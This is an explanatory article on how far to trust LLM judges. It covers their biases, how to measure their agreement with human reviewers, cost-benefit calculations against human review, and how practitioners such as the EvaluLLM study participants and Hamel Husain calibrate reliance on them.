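# How far to trust LLM judges: balancing automated evaluation against human review

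## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean to trust one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to produce text. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades, labels or compares the outputs of AI systems, such as chatbots, summarisers or tools that answer legal questions. The judge is usually another general-purpose model working from written instructions.

Developers use judges because people read slowly. Suppose a company has logged 10,000 answers from its customer-service chatbot and wants to know which are good enough (all figures for this company are illustrative). A judge can grade the whole log in minutes, while the company's reviewers have time for about 400 answers. Human review, meaning a person's own assessment of an output, covers about 4% of the log. For the other roughly 9,600 answers, the company can act on the judge's verdicts or have no verdicts at all.

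### Inputs, outputs and formats

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under evaluation, C is the accompanying context and ŷ is the verdict. The context normally holds the task or question and the grading criteria, often as a rubric that describes what each grade means. Sometimes it also holds a reference answer, which is a response known to be correct. The verdict can be a score, a preference or a written critique.

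A judge may grade one output at a time. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reproduces a prompt for this that contains a question, a response, a reference answer that would earn the top score of 5, and a rubric for factual correctness. The judge writes feedback first, then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. In simpler versions, the judge answers only yes or no, or pass or fail.

In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two outputs. The pairwise prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) gives the judge a question and two answers, and asks for a short explanation followed by A, B or a tie. It also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes variants that forbid ties and others that split them into "both good" and "both bad".

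Each format has drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so one question takes 45 comparisons for 10 chatbots and 190 for 20. Single grades avoid this, but they may miss small differences between two answers, and they tend to shift when the developer changes the judge model. Gu and colleagues also report that judges agree more closely with people when comparing answers than when scoring them. The company with 10,000 logged answers has nothing to compare them with, so it would grade them one at a time. It would compare pairs of answers when choosing between its current chatbot and a replacement.

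In both formats, the basic judge can use only the prompt and what it retains from training. If the chatbot wrote "I have cancelled your order", the judge cannot determine from the text alone whether the order was cancelled. A newer class of judges, which You et al. call agentic, can search the web, run code or inspect files before giving a verdict.

### From word overlap to model judges

Before LLM judges, developers who could not afford human review relied on fixed metrics. The best known, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. They are cheap to run and give the same result every time. They work tolerably when good outputs resemble one another, but badly when a good answer can take many forms. For example, if the reference answer is "We accept returns within 30 days of purchase," a chatbot that writes "You have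 a month to send it back" is nearly right but shares no words with it, while the wrong answer "We accept returns within 90 days of purchase" matches all but one.

Zheng and colleagues made the case for using a model instead. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 expert-level human graders, mostly graduate students. Their judge was GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders on 85% of first-turn comparisons, and the graders agreed with each other on 81%. The headline figure of "over 80% agreement" comes from this easier version of the test. When ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers are counted, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and the graders and 63% among the graders.

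The practice then spread beyond chatbot rankings. Developers now use judge verdicts as rewards in training and to filter synthetic data, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in commercial systems. But *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies using a judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

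### Known errors

**Position bias** is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular slot of the prompt, regardless of its content. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges the same pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far slot A's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model that picked one slot about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also repeated their verdicts almost perfectly from run to run, so consistency is not evidence that a judge is right. The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues used, is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

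**Length bias**, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding reworded copies of the lists they already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Recent evidence is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used pairs that included padded and shortened answers, found that most of its judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. A team cannot assume either result will hold for its own judge and answers.

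**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, and **family preference** is the same tendency towards outputs from related models. Both are hard to measure, because a strong model may rank its own answers highly because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The other judges are models too, so the gap shows that judges disagree, but not which of them a clinician would agree with. *Play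 Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own family, after adjusting for quality.

When an LLM judge misses a factual error, the problem has more to do with knowledge than taste. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives two causes. The judge may never have learned the fact, as with recent events or obscure names, or it may have the knowledge and still produce a confident wrong verdict. In both cases, the verdict contains no sign that it is unreliable.

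A reference answer helps a judge check facts, but only if the judge grades against it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing the reference with a different name and giving judges a candidate answer that matched the replacement. Judges sometimes marked the matching answer incorrect because the new reference contradicted what they had learned in training. A company that changed its refund policy last month could have the same problem if its judge grades by the old policy despite having a correct reference.

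### Judge verdicts against human verdicts

These errors can lead the judge to pass a bad answer or fail a good one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. To measure both, the company draws 400 answers at random from its log. Its reviewers mark each answer good or bad, and the judge separately passes or fails it. The counts below are illustrative.

| | Reviewers: good | Reviewers: bad | Total |
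|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 304 | 32 | 336 |
| **Judge: fail** | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| **Total** | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 304 of 320, or 95%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, 48 of 80, or 60%. Raw agreement is the share of all outputs on which the judge and the reviewers match: 304 plus 48, out of 400, or 88%. (In medical testing a "positive" is usually the illness. Here it is a good answer, following Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.)

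Raw agreement is an average of the other two figures, weighted by how common good and bad answers are:

agreement = (share good × sensitivity) + (share bad × specificity) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

Most answers in this log are good, so the judge's weakness on bad ones barely lowers its overall agreement with the reviewers. Lee and colleagues consider the extreme case of a judge that passes everything, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. On this sample it would agree with the reviewers 80% of the time without catching a single bad answer. This makes it hard to decide how high agreement should be before a team relies on a judge.

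A judge with nearly the same agreement rate can make mostly the opposite kind of error. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering on Korean statutes, the judge matched human evaluators on 88.3% of answers. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that people had accepted, which leaves only 0.9% where it did the reverse. Many of the wrong rejections happened because the judge treated short official reference answers as complete and marked down responses that added correct detail.

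Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that judges with similar accuracy can err in different directions. They tested 60 judge designs, which combined ten models with different prompts and levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw a question, an answer and the correct answer, and the designs were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On items where nearly all designs agreed, some models erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Longer instructions made most judges stricter. The accuracy figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers treated the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed.

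Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a way to settle disputes. The graders in the 2023 study disagreed on about one in five non-tied comparisons. Some of the 48 mismatches in the company's table may be the reviewers' mistakes.

### Trust and reliance

Engineers had to decide how far to trust autopilots and factory controls long before language models existed. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and for an LLM judge it means acting on a verdict without checking it. People's reliance on a judge doesn't always match their trust in it. A reviewer who doubts the judge may accept its verdicts because a deadline is near, and another who trusts it may reread everything because company policy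 requires it. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when fully understanding the automation is impractical. This applies to LLM judges, since few users can say why a judge gave a particular grade.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance on automation fails. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground because the crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

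Over-reliance on a judge means accepting verdicts that are wrong. If the company's sample is representative, the judge will pass 8,400 of the 10,000 answers, and 800 of those will be bad. A team that accepts every pass without checking will miss all 800. Under-reliance means rejecting or redoing verdicts that are right. The same judge will fail 1,600 answers, 400 of them good. A reviewer who sees several of these mistakes may stop using the judge and go back to reading every answer, including the 8,800 it graded correctly.

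Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who had ignored how rare the fault was. The same problem can affect an LLM judge. Suppose the chatbot improves until only 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will then flag 60 bad answers and 495 good ones, so about nine in ten of its alarms will be false. The judge would seem worse to reviewers, although only the chatbot had changed.

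Nor does one level of trust suit every task. A judge may grade politeness well and refund rules badly, and Lee and See argue that a person's trust should follow such differences between functions. (They call this the functional specificity of trust, which is unrelated to the specificity in the table above.)

### Meanings of "calibration"

*Trust calibration* is the match between how far a user relies on the judge and how reliable it is on the task at hand. Lee and See call relying on it too much overtrust and relying on it too little distrust. *Confidence calibration* is the match between the judge's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right. A judge with good confidence calibration is right on about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. A *calibration set*, such as the company's 400 answers, is a set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge, which a team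 uses to measure the judge's errors.

A user's trust in a judge can be poorly calibrated even when the judge's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a judge reports 60% confidence in each verdict in a batch and is right on 60% of them. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user who accepts the whole batch unchecked still accepts four wrong verdicts in every ten.

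## What does an LLM judge save once all its costs are counted?

An LLM judge can grade an output for about a cent, while a person may cost several dollars. The judge's fee is only one entry in the account, however. A team must also write and test the grading criteria and pay people to label a calibration set. It then pays for human review of escalated cases, meaning those the judge is unsure of, and of an audit sample, which people read whatever the judge's confidence. Finally, it bears the harm done by bad outputs that the judge passes. For N outputs,

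cost of the judge route = S + hL + jN + h(eN + A) + dM

where S is the cost of setting up, h is the price of one human review, L is the number of calibration labels, j is the judge's fee per output, e is the share of outputs escalated to people, A is the size of the audit sample, M is the number of bad outputs that nobody catches, and d is the average harm each one does. Human review of everything costs hN, plus d for every error the reviewers miss. Costs that both routes share, such as deciding what counts as a good answer, cancel out.

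### Judge fees

The fee for an LLM judge depends on the model and on how much text it reads and writes. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) prices a typical call to judge a system that answers from company documents. The judge reads 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at $3 per million and writes 400 at $12 per million, for a total of about $0.014. *SP^2DPO* (2026) multiplies the cost of a call by the number of items, the calls per item and an allowance for retries, and warns that the total can dominate an experiment's budget. Running each comparison in both orders to counter position bias doubles the cost.

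*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured fees per 1,000 judgements of about $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, $0.39 for GPT-4.1 mini and $0.044 for JEV, a commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text. Over 4,850 judgements, JEV was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, but it was 7 to 28 points less accurate on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles.

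More expensive judges are not reliably better. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had dozens of models check the same professional reports against criteria written by experts. They scored each model on its agreement with the experts, with a penalty for favouring particular models. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $41.46 for a full pass and scored 78.2, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, cost $0.50 and scored 76.7. The most expensive judge, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning, cost $62.64 and scored 70.9.

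A very cheap system may not save money if it does the job poorly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared automated reviewers of research papers. The cheapest cost about a cent per paper, while two others cost about $0.50. Its price was low partly because it read a truncated version of each paper, and it could not reliably detect errors.

### People's time

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. Its rubrics split the work of replicating 20 papers into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. Each rubric took many tens of hours to write and required help from one of the paper's authors. Human graders would need a rubric too, but perhaps a coarser one, since the researchers expect more reliable judges to need less detail.

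*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, reports both physician pay and computing use. Physicians received about 860,000 yen, or several thousand dollars, for roughly 80 hours spent creating and reviewing 80 cases. Commercial model fees came to $60, including $15 for comparing candidate judges. The main judge also ran for 42.9 hours on local hardware, including 17.4 hours of superseded runs and regrading that a budget based on one clean run would have missed.

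The human labels used to calibrate a judge can cost more than the judging. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, the judge cost $0.27 per report and $629 in total. To validate the judging, ten PhD-level annotators labelled 3,695 report-criterion pairs, with two independent labels per pair and a third person settling disagreements. Even at one minute per label and $50 an hour (illustrative figures), the initial labels would cost about $6,200, ten times as much as the judge. Lee and colleagues show that correcting a judge's bias requires human labels, so a team cannot simply skip this step.

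Human review can also cost more than it first appears to. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared how people and models interpret "they", paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples. Discarding the work of people who failed the researchers' checks raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students had cost $68.75.

### Published comparisons

Some studies report the cost or time of having people and an LLM judge do the same grading. Starace and colleagues did this, and so did Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) for summaries of patient records, in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) did it for models' written reasoning about persuasive images.

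| Task and date | LLM judge | People | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to replicate a research paper, April 2025 (Starace and colleagues) | $66 | $1,200: 12 hours at an assumed $100 an hour | Writing the rubric, and human grades for testing the judge |
| Summary of patient records, May 2025 (Croxford and colleagues) | $0.05 and 22 seconds | About 10 minutes of a physician's time | Developing the grading form, and physicians' reference scores |
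| Reasoning about an image, May 2026 (*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*) | $0.017 and 2 seconds | $0.60: three people for a minute each at $12 an hour | Recruiting and training annotators |

The judge is about 18 times cheaper than people in the first row and 35 times cheaper in the last, but both human costs are based on assumed rates and times. The PaperBench judge is also less accurate than an expert. Its verdicts matched expert ones with an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and random marking scored 0.49. A stronger model, o1, scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, nearly 13 times as much.

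Croxford and colleagues report a 96% cut in evaluation time, but that figure counts only the time to run the judge. It leaves out the work of developing the grading form and collecting the physicians' scores, which was done in an earlier study. The researchers measured agreement with those physicians using the median of seven judge runs per summary. At 5 cents a run, that would cost about 35 cents per summary, still far less than ten minutes of a physician's time.

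An expensive model saves little when the alternative is cheap crowd work. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost $0.36 per example, compared with £0.41 (about $0.55) for labels from three crowdworkers. A self-hosted model would cost about $0.0025. The gap was much wider in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), where 5,000 human labels on TikTok comments cost $416 and nearly 26,000 from GPT-5.2 cost $28. Both studies labelled existing text, but the same arithmetic applies to grading AI outputs.

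### A worked example

Suppose human review costs $3 an output and the judge costs $0.01. Setting up the judge costs $1,200, and 500 calibration labels cost another $1,500. (These and all other figures for this example are illustrative.)

| | 1,000 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Calibration labels | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Judge fees | $10 | $100 |
| **Judge route without escalation** | **$2,710** | **$2,800** |
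| Human review of an escalated 20% | $600 | $6,000 |
| **Judge route with escalation** | **$3,310** | **$8,800** |
| **Human review of everything** | **$3,000** | **$30,000** |

For 10,000 outputs, the judge saves 91% without escalation and 71% with it. Escalation accounts for more than two-thirds of the $8,800 total, and the judge's fees for about 1%, so escalating fewer cases can save more than switching to a cheaper model.

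For 1,000 outputs, the judge saves only about 10%, and with escalation it costs more than reading every output. The calibration labels already cover half the batch, so the team pays $1,210 in set-up and fees to avoid reading the other 500 outputs, which would cost $1,500.

The break-even point is the fixed cost divided by the saving on each output:

N = (1,200 + 1,500) / (3 − 0.01) ≈ 903

Escalating 20% of outputs adds $0.60 to the average cost of each one, which moves the break-even point to about 1,130.

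The team makes these savings only if it would otherwise have paid for full human review. The company with 10,000 chatbot answers has too few reviewers for that, so the judge adds $2,800 to its costs. If the company only wants to estimate what share of its answers are good, the 500 human labels may be enough on their own.

### Missed errors

The example so far assigns no cost to wrong verdicts. At the error rates in the company's sample, the judge would pass 800 bad outputs out of 10,000. If human reviewers would have caught all of them, an average cost of $34 per missed error would cancel the judge's $27,200 saving.

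At $5 per error, using the judge costs $6,800, much less than the $30,000 for people to read everything. At $50 per error, it costs $42,800, and human review is the better choice. Human review becomes cheaper once each error costs more than $34, but reviewers make mistakes too, and if they would have missed 200 of the bad outputs, that threshold rises to about $45. The judge also fails 400 good outputs, and rewriting them at $3 each would add $1,200.

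Escalation can change the result again. If the escalated 20% contains half of the missed errors, and people catch them, 400 remain at $50 each and the total is $28,800, slightly less than full human review. If the team picks the 20% at random, it catches only 160 of the missed errors and the total is $40,800. The same $6,000 of human review therefore saves $12,000 more when the judge's uncertainty predicts its errors this well.

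The harm per error is usually the hardest figure to estimate. A chatbot's bad answers may range from a clumsy apology to a promise of a refund that the company must honour, and an average can hide a few very expensive cases. A team can instead calculate, as above, the harm per error at which the judge stops saving money, then ask whether errors in its own case are likely to cost more.

### Paying for a more accurate judge

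In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (April 2026), Lail and Markham tested several ways to improve a judge without retraining it. They work at Composo AI, which sells LLM evaluation. Their test had 1,753 questions with four answers each. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three, so a tie for first counted as a failure.

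| Judge and technique | Accuracy | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score per answer (baseline) | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| Adding a one-sentence criterion for the type of task | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Averaging eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Criterion and eight scores | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, criterion and eight scores | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, criterion and eight scores | 85.8% | 1.3 |

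Eight scores cost five times as much as one, not eight times, because the cost estimates include the input text only once per request. Three scores gave about 70% of the gain. The cheaper models benefited most from averaging, and the best result in the study came from one of them.

Some of the improvement is specific to this test. The baseline judge gave each answer one score and produced ties 20.4% of the time. Averaging eight scores cut that to 4.5%, since averages rarely match exactly. Breaking ties at random would probably have recovered part of the gain at no extra cost. A company that grades single answers as pass or fail has no ties, so it should expect a smaller benefit until its own calibration set shows otherwise.

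Two other techniques were not worth their cost. Showing the judge an example that another call had already scored raised accuracy by one or two points when the judge gave a single score, but by almost nothing when eight scores were averaged. Using the variation in the smaller model's scores to decide when to call the larger one reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini was more accurate and cost less.

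Li and colleagues had more success with escalation between judges. They accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of tasks, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the fee because it had to escalate 74% of pairs. The method probably did better than Lail and Markham's partly because GPT-6 costs 277 times as much as JEV, while their larger model cost only about three times as much as their smaller one. Lail and Markham's warning signal was also weak, scoring 0.60 at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

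Better criteria can also make a cheap judge sufficient. In *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese chatbot conversations, three judges from different developers ranked 16 models differently when they gave overall scores, but all produced the same ranking when they answered a list of yes-or-no questions instead. The cheapest judge cost $2.10 per model tested. The judges may still have reached different verdicts on individual answers, so this result better supports using a cheap judge to choose between models than to check individual outputs.

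Adding judges to a panel raises the fees, and *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that it also uses up human labels, which the team needs to learn how to combine the verdicts and then to validate the combination. The extra judges may not catch different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges costing from about $0.01 to $4.11 per 1,000 graded pairs and found that they were wrong in the same places.

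In the worked example, paying 5.3 times the fee for 10,000 outputs would raise the cost of the judge route from $2,800 to $3,230. If a missed error costs $50, preventing nine of them would cover the increase.

### Repeated use and single decisions

A judge's fixed costs matter less the more a team reuses it. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example at Canvas Medical, which makes software that turns recordings of medical consultations into chart entries. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing and validating rubrics, worth about $91,900 at the study's rate of $100 an hour. A judge then applied the rubrics to seven versions of the software, which each wrote ten notes per case for 823 cases. Spread over those 57,610 notes, the clinicians' time comes to about $1.60 per note, and testing another version requires no new rubrics.

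Canvas Medical funded the study, which reports a roughly 1,000-fold saving. That figure covers only the cost of writing a rubric, $29.50 for a clinician and $0.02 for a model, and excludes the cost of grading. The clinicians' rubrics, unlike the model's, also had to pass a validation test.

An LLM judge can save money even on small batches if the team grades them often. If a team tests 500 outputs after every prompt change, at the prices in the worked example, human review costs $1,500 each time. The judge costs $2,705 for the first test and $155 for each later one ($5 in fees and $150 for an audit sample of 50). In total, the judge is slightly cheaper after two tests ($2,860 against $3,000) and much cheaper after twelve ($4,410 against $18,000). The same pattern applies to continuous monitoring of a live chatbot, where the team grades each day's log instead of testing after each prompt change.

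Any saving depends on the calibration labels remaining useful. If each prompt change altered the outputs so much that the team needed 500 new labels, it would still pay people $1,500 every time, and the judge would save nothing.

When a judge is used for a single high-stakes decision, its fixed costs can't be spread over later uses, and it can save at most the price of one human review. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists. But if a wrong verdict would do $100,000 of harm and the judge is wrong 2% of the time (both figures illustrative), the expected cost of relying on it is $2,000, enough to pay for four hours of the oncologist's time. The 2% is also an average over past cases, and this case may be harder than most.

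## How do practitioners decide how far to rely on a judge?

Teams often try a judge on a small batch, compare its verdicts with their own and rewrite its instructions, then rely on it more once the verdicts agree often enough. They decide what counts as enough mostly from experience, and published accounts seldom mention a break-even calculation. Most teams keep people reviewing at least some outputs.

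### The EvaluLLM study

In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM Research (2024) treated this decision as a trade-off between trust in the judge and the money it could save, and asked what users would need to balance the two. They interviewed eight practitioners at a large technology company, most of them data scientists, who had all evaluated language models in the past year. Each practitioner tried EvaluLLM, a prototype tool, while sharing a screen and thinking aloud.

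Everyone had to find the best model for writing headlines for CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each user wrote a prompt for the headlines, chose the models to compare, and described in a blank text box what makes a headline good. A judge then compared the headlines two at a time, and EvaluLLM ranked the models by the share of comparisons they won. To check the judge, the user picked the best headline for an article without seeing which model had written each one. EvaluLLM then showed how often the user's choices matched the judge's.

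The practitioners did not want to run the judge on everything at once. One pointed out that a team might work through 1,000 examples before finding that its criteria needed changing. This person planned to refine the judge until it reached a decent agreement rate and then "let it go wild". Another wanted feedback on agreement while still rating headlines: "Tell me when to quit." EvaluLLM showed the agreement rate but gave no target for it, and with only ten articles in the test set, each choice could change the rate considerably.

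Participants found it hard to write the criteria. One struggled to say what made a good headline before seeing any. Participants tended to start with accuracy and turn to style later, and they expected to revise the criteria several times. They also wanted results for each criterion, because a single win rate doesn't show when one model is more accurate and another writes better.

Participants knew about the biases of LLM judges and wanted to see what the tool did about them. They asked for the exact prompt the judge received. One noticed that the same model always seemed to appear first and asked whether the system switched positions at random. Others worried that the judge might be one of the models under test.

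Their priorities also changed over the life of a project. At the prototype stage, a team wants to know whether an idea works, so it tests one or two well-known models, mainly for accuracy. In production, it turns to user feedback and monitors for new problems. A judge that was good enough to choose a model for the prototype may not be good enough to monitor the finished product.

Pan and colleagues made nine design recommendations for LLM-judge tools. The main one is to refine the criteria on a small, varied sample, with people reviewing the outputs on which the judge has low confidence, before grading the full dataset. During refinement, the tool should immediately show users how each change to the criteria alters the verdicts. It should also offer editable templates, suggest revisions for people to approve, and flag conflicting criteria. After a user corrects a disagreement with the judge,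 it should bring up similar cases to check that the correction worked. Other recommendations are to compare different prompts and settings, and to use reference answers as a project accumulates them. To support trust, the tool should disclose the judge's prompt and its safeguards against bias, such as swapping the order of answers.

The study's evidence for these ideas is limited to what eight people from one company said they needed on one task. The researchers did not build or test the recommended features. They also did not measure trust calibration, so it is unknown whether seeing the agreement rate led anyone to accept more of the judge's correct verdicts and fewer of its wrong ones. A user who sees 90% agreement after ten ratings could easily trust the judge more than ten ratings justify.

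### Dividing the work in one team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) follows a team at a private US university that was building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 and observed about 71 hours of its work. The team had three developers, and their experts were mainly consultants from the university's teaching centre.

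The study identifies four practices, all shaped by how little expert time the team could get:

- **Workarounds for collecting data.** The developers wanted recordings of real consultations but gave up the idea because recording might damage lecturers' trust in the service. Four staged conversations produced too little usable text. The team then built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts typed replies to it, producing more than 130 dialogues.
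- **Synthetic data.** These dialogues were too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 more in the same style. It ran out of time to evaluate them directly.
- **Writing criteria with experts.** The developers' own draft criteria, based on online guidance, were too generic. Pairs of experts revised them in three 90-minute workshops.
- **Hybrid evaluation.** Experts, developers and an LLM judge each did part of the grading.

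At first, the team asked experts to grade the chatbot's conversations. The experts had to read each one in full, decide which criteria applied, and justify every rating, which soon proved too tedious. The developers took over because they thought the workshops had taught them how the experts would grade. They adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, then used it to apply the criteria at scale and compare InstructAI with a standard GPT model.

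This arrangement saved the experts' time, but it meant the team matched the judge partly to the developers' idea of expert judgement. Szymanski and colleagues do not report how closely the developers' grades matched the experts'. If the developers had misunderstood a criterion, the judge could have agreed with them and still been wrong. The technical lead also called the judge "kind of a black box", because a small addition to the prompt could change its scores.

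The team dropped criteria on which most scores were perfect, because those criteria did not help to tell the models apart. That is reasonable for comparing models but risky for checking single answers. For example, the consultants stressed that lecturers often confide in them. If two chatbots nearly always pass a criterion on confidentiality, it might do little to separate them, but a rare failure on it could be the most serious one.

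The workshops support some of what the EvaluLLM participants said. Experts lost track of whether they were grading the chatbot or the criteria, and they began to understand the judge's role only after seeing sample scores with explanations. They could not see how editing the criteria changed the scores, so they made only minor edits, and one expert asked for live updates. The study covers one team at one university and ends before deployment, so it cannot show whether the team's reliance on the judge was justified.

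### Husain's procedure

Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, recommends giving one expert much more authority. His guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, sets out a procedure that he calls critique shadowing:

1. Find the "principal domain expert", the person whose judgement matters most to the product. For a support chatbot, this might be the director of customer service.
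2. Collect varied interactions that cover the product's features, the situations it will meet and the kinds of people who use it. If real logs are scarce, a model can write the users' messages.
3. Have the expert mark each interaction pass or fail and write a critique that a new employee could follow.
4. Fix any obvious faults in the product before building a judge.
5. Put some of the expert's critiques into the judge's prompt as examples. Compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's, and revise the prompt until agreement is acceptable.
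6. Run the judge on new interactions, find where failures are most common, and sort them by cause.
7. Build specialised judges only for problems that this analysis reveals.

The team repeats the process periodically and whenever something important changes, such as the model behind the product.

Husain used the procedure at Honeycomb, a software company, on a tool that turns plain-English questions into database queries. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time. Raw agreement was a fair summary because about half of the test queries were bad. Husain warns that it can mislead when one outcome is much more common, as in the customer-service log where 80% of answers are good.

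Most of the procedure is based on experience. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure, which he calls a heuristic. He also uses his judgement to decide how often to repeat the human review. The three rounds at Honeycomb come from one project with no comparison group, and the guide does not give the number of queries behind the 90% figure. If 27 out of 30 had matched, for example, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 74% and 97%.

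Carter also received the judge's critiques and verdicts in a spreadsheet before filling in his own. Seeing them first could have anchored him, pulling his grades towards the judge's. He said that reading the judge's reasoning exposed inconsistencies in how he had graded edge cases. His standards may have improved, or they may have moved towards the judge's, and either change would raise his agreement with the judge. A better test would have the expert grade a fresh batch before seeing the judge's verdicts.

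Simple verdicts have more support than the rest of the procedure. Husain cites a project in which sorting outputs into categories was more reliable than rating them numerically, and the Portuguese benchmark *Prosa* found that judges ranked models more consistently when they answered yes-or-no questions. Neither result shows that pass or fail is always best. Lail and Markham improved a judge's choice among four answers by averaging scores from 1 to 10, which preserves small differences that a pass-or-fail verdict discards.

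Relying on one expert makes the labels more consistent but hides disagreement, so it is harder to defend where reasonable people disagree. The InstructAI team chose consultants, researchers and professors for their different views of good teaching. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) describes a team whose chatbot struck a young Black woman as patronising, although nobody on the team had noticed a problem. A judge trained to match any one of those developers would probably have passed the chatbot.

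Husain doesn't recommend a judge for every project. An independent developer who knows the subject and can read enough of the data in a few hours may not need one at first. If agreement remains poor after several revisions, a team may have to rely more on human labels. He calls building a judge a "hack" for getting people to look carefully at their data, which he considers more valuable than the judge itself.

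### Surveys of practice

Surveys give a rough idea of how common each method is. The most detailed, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is larger, but LangChain sells software for evaluating agents. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed people building a wider range of products, most of whom had no dedicated evaluation team.

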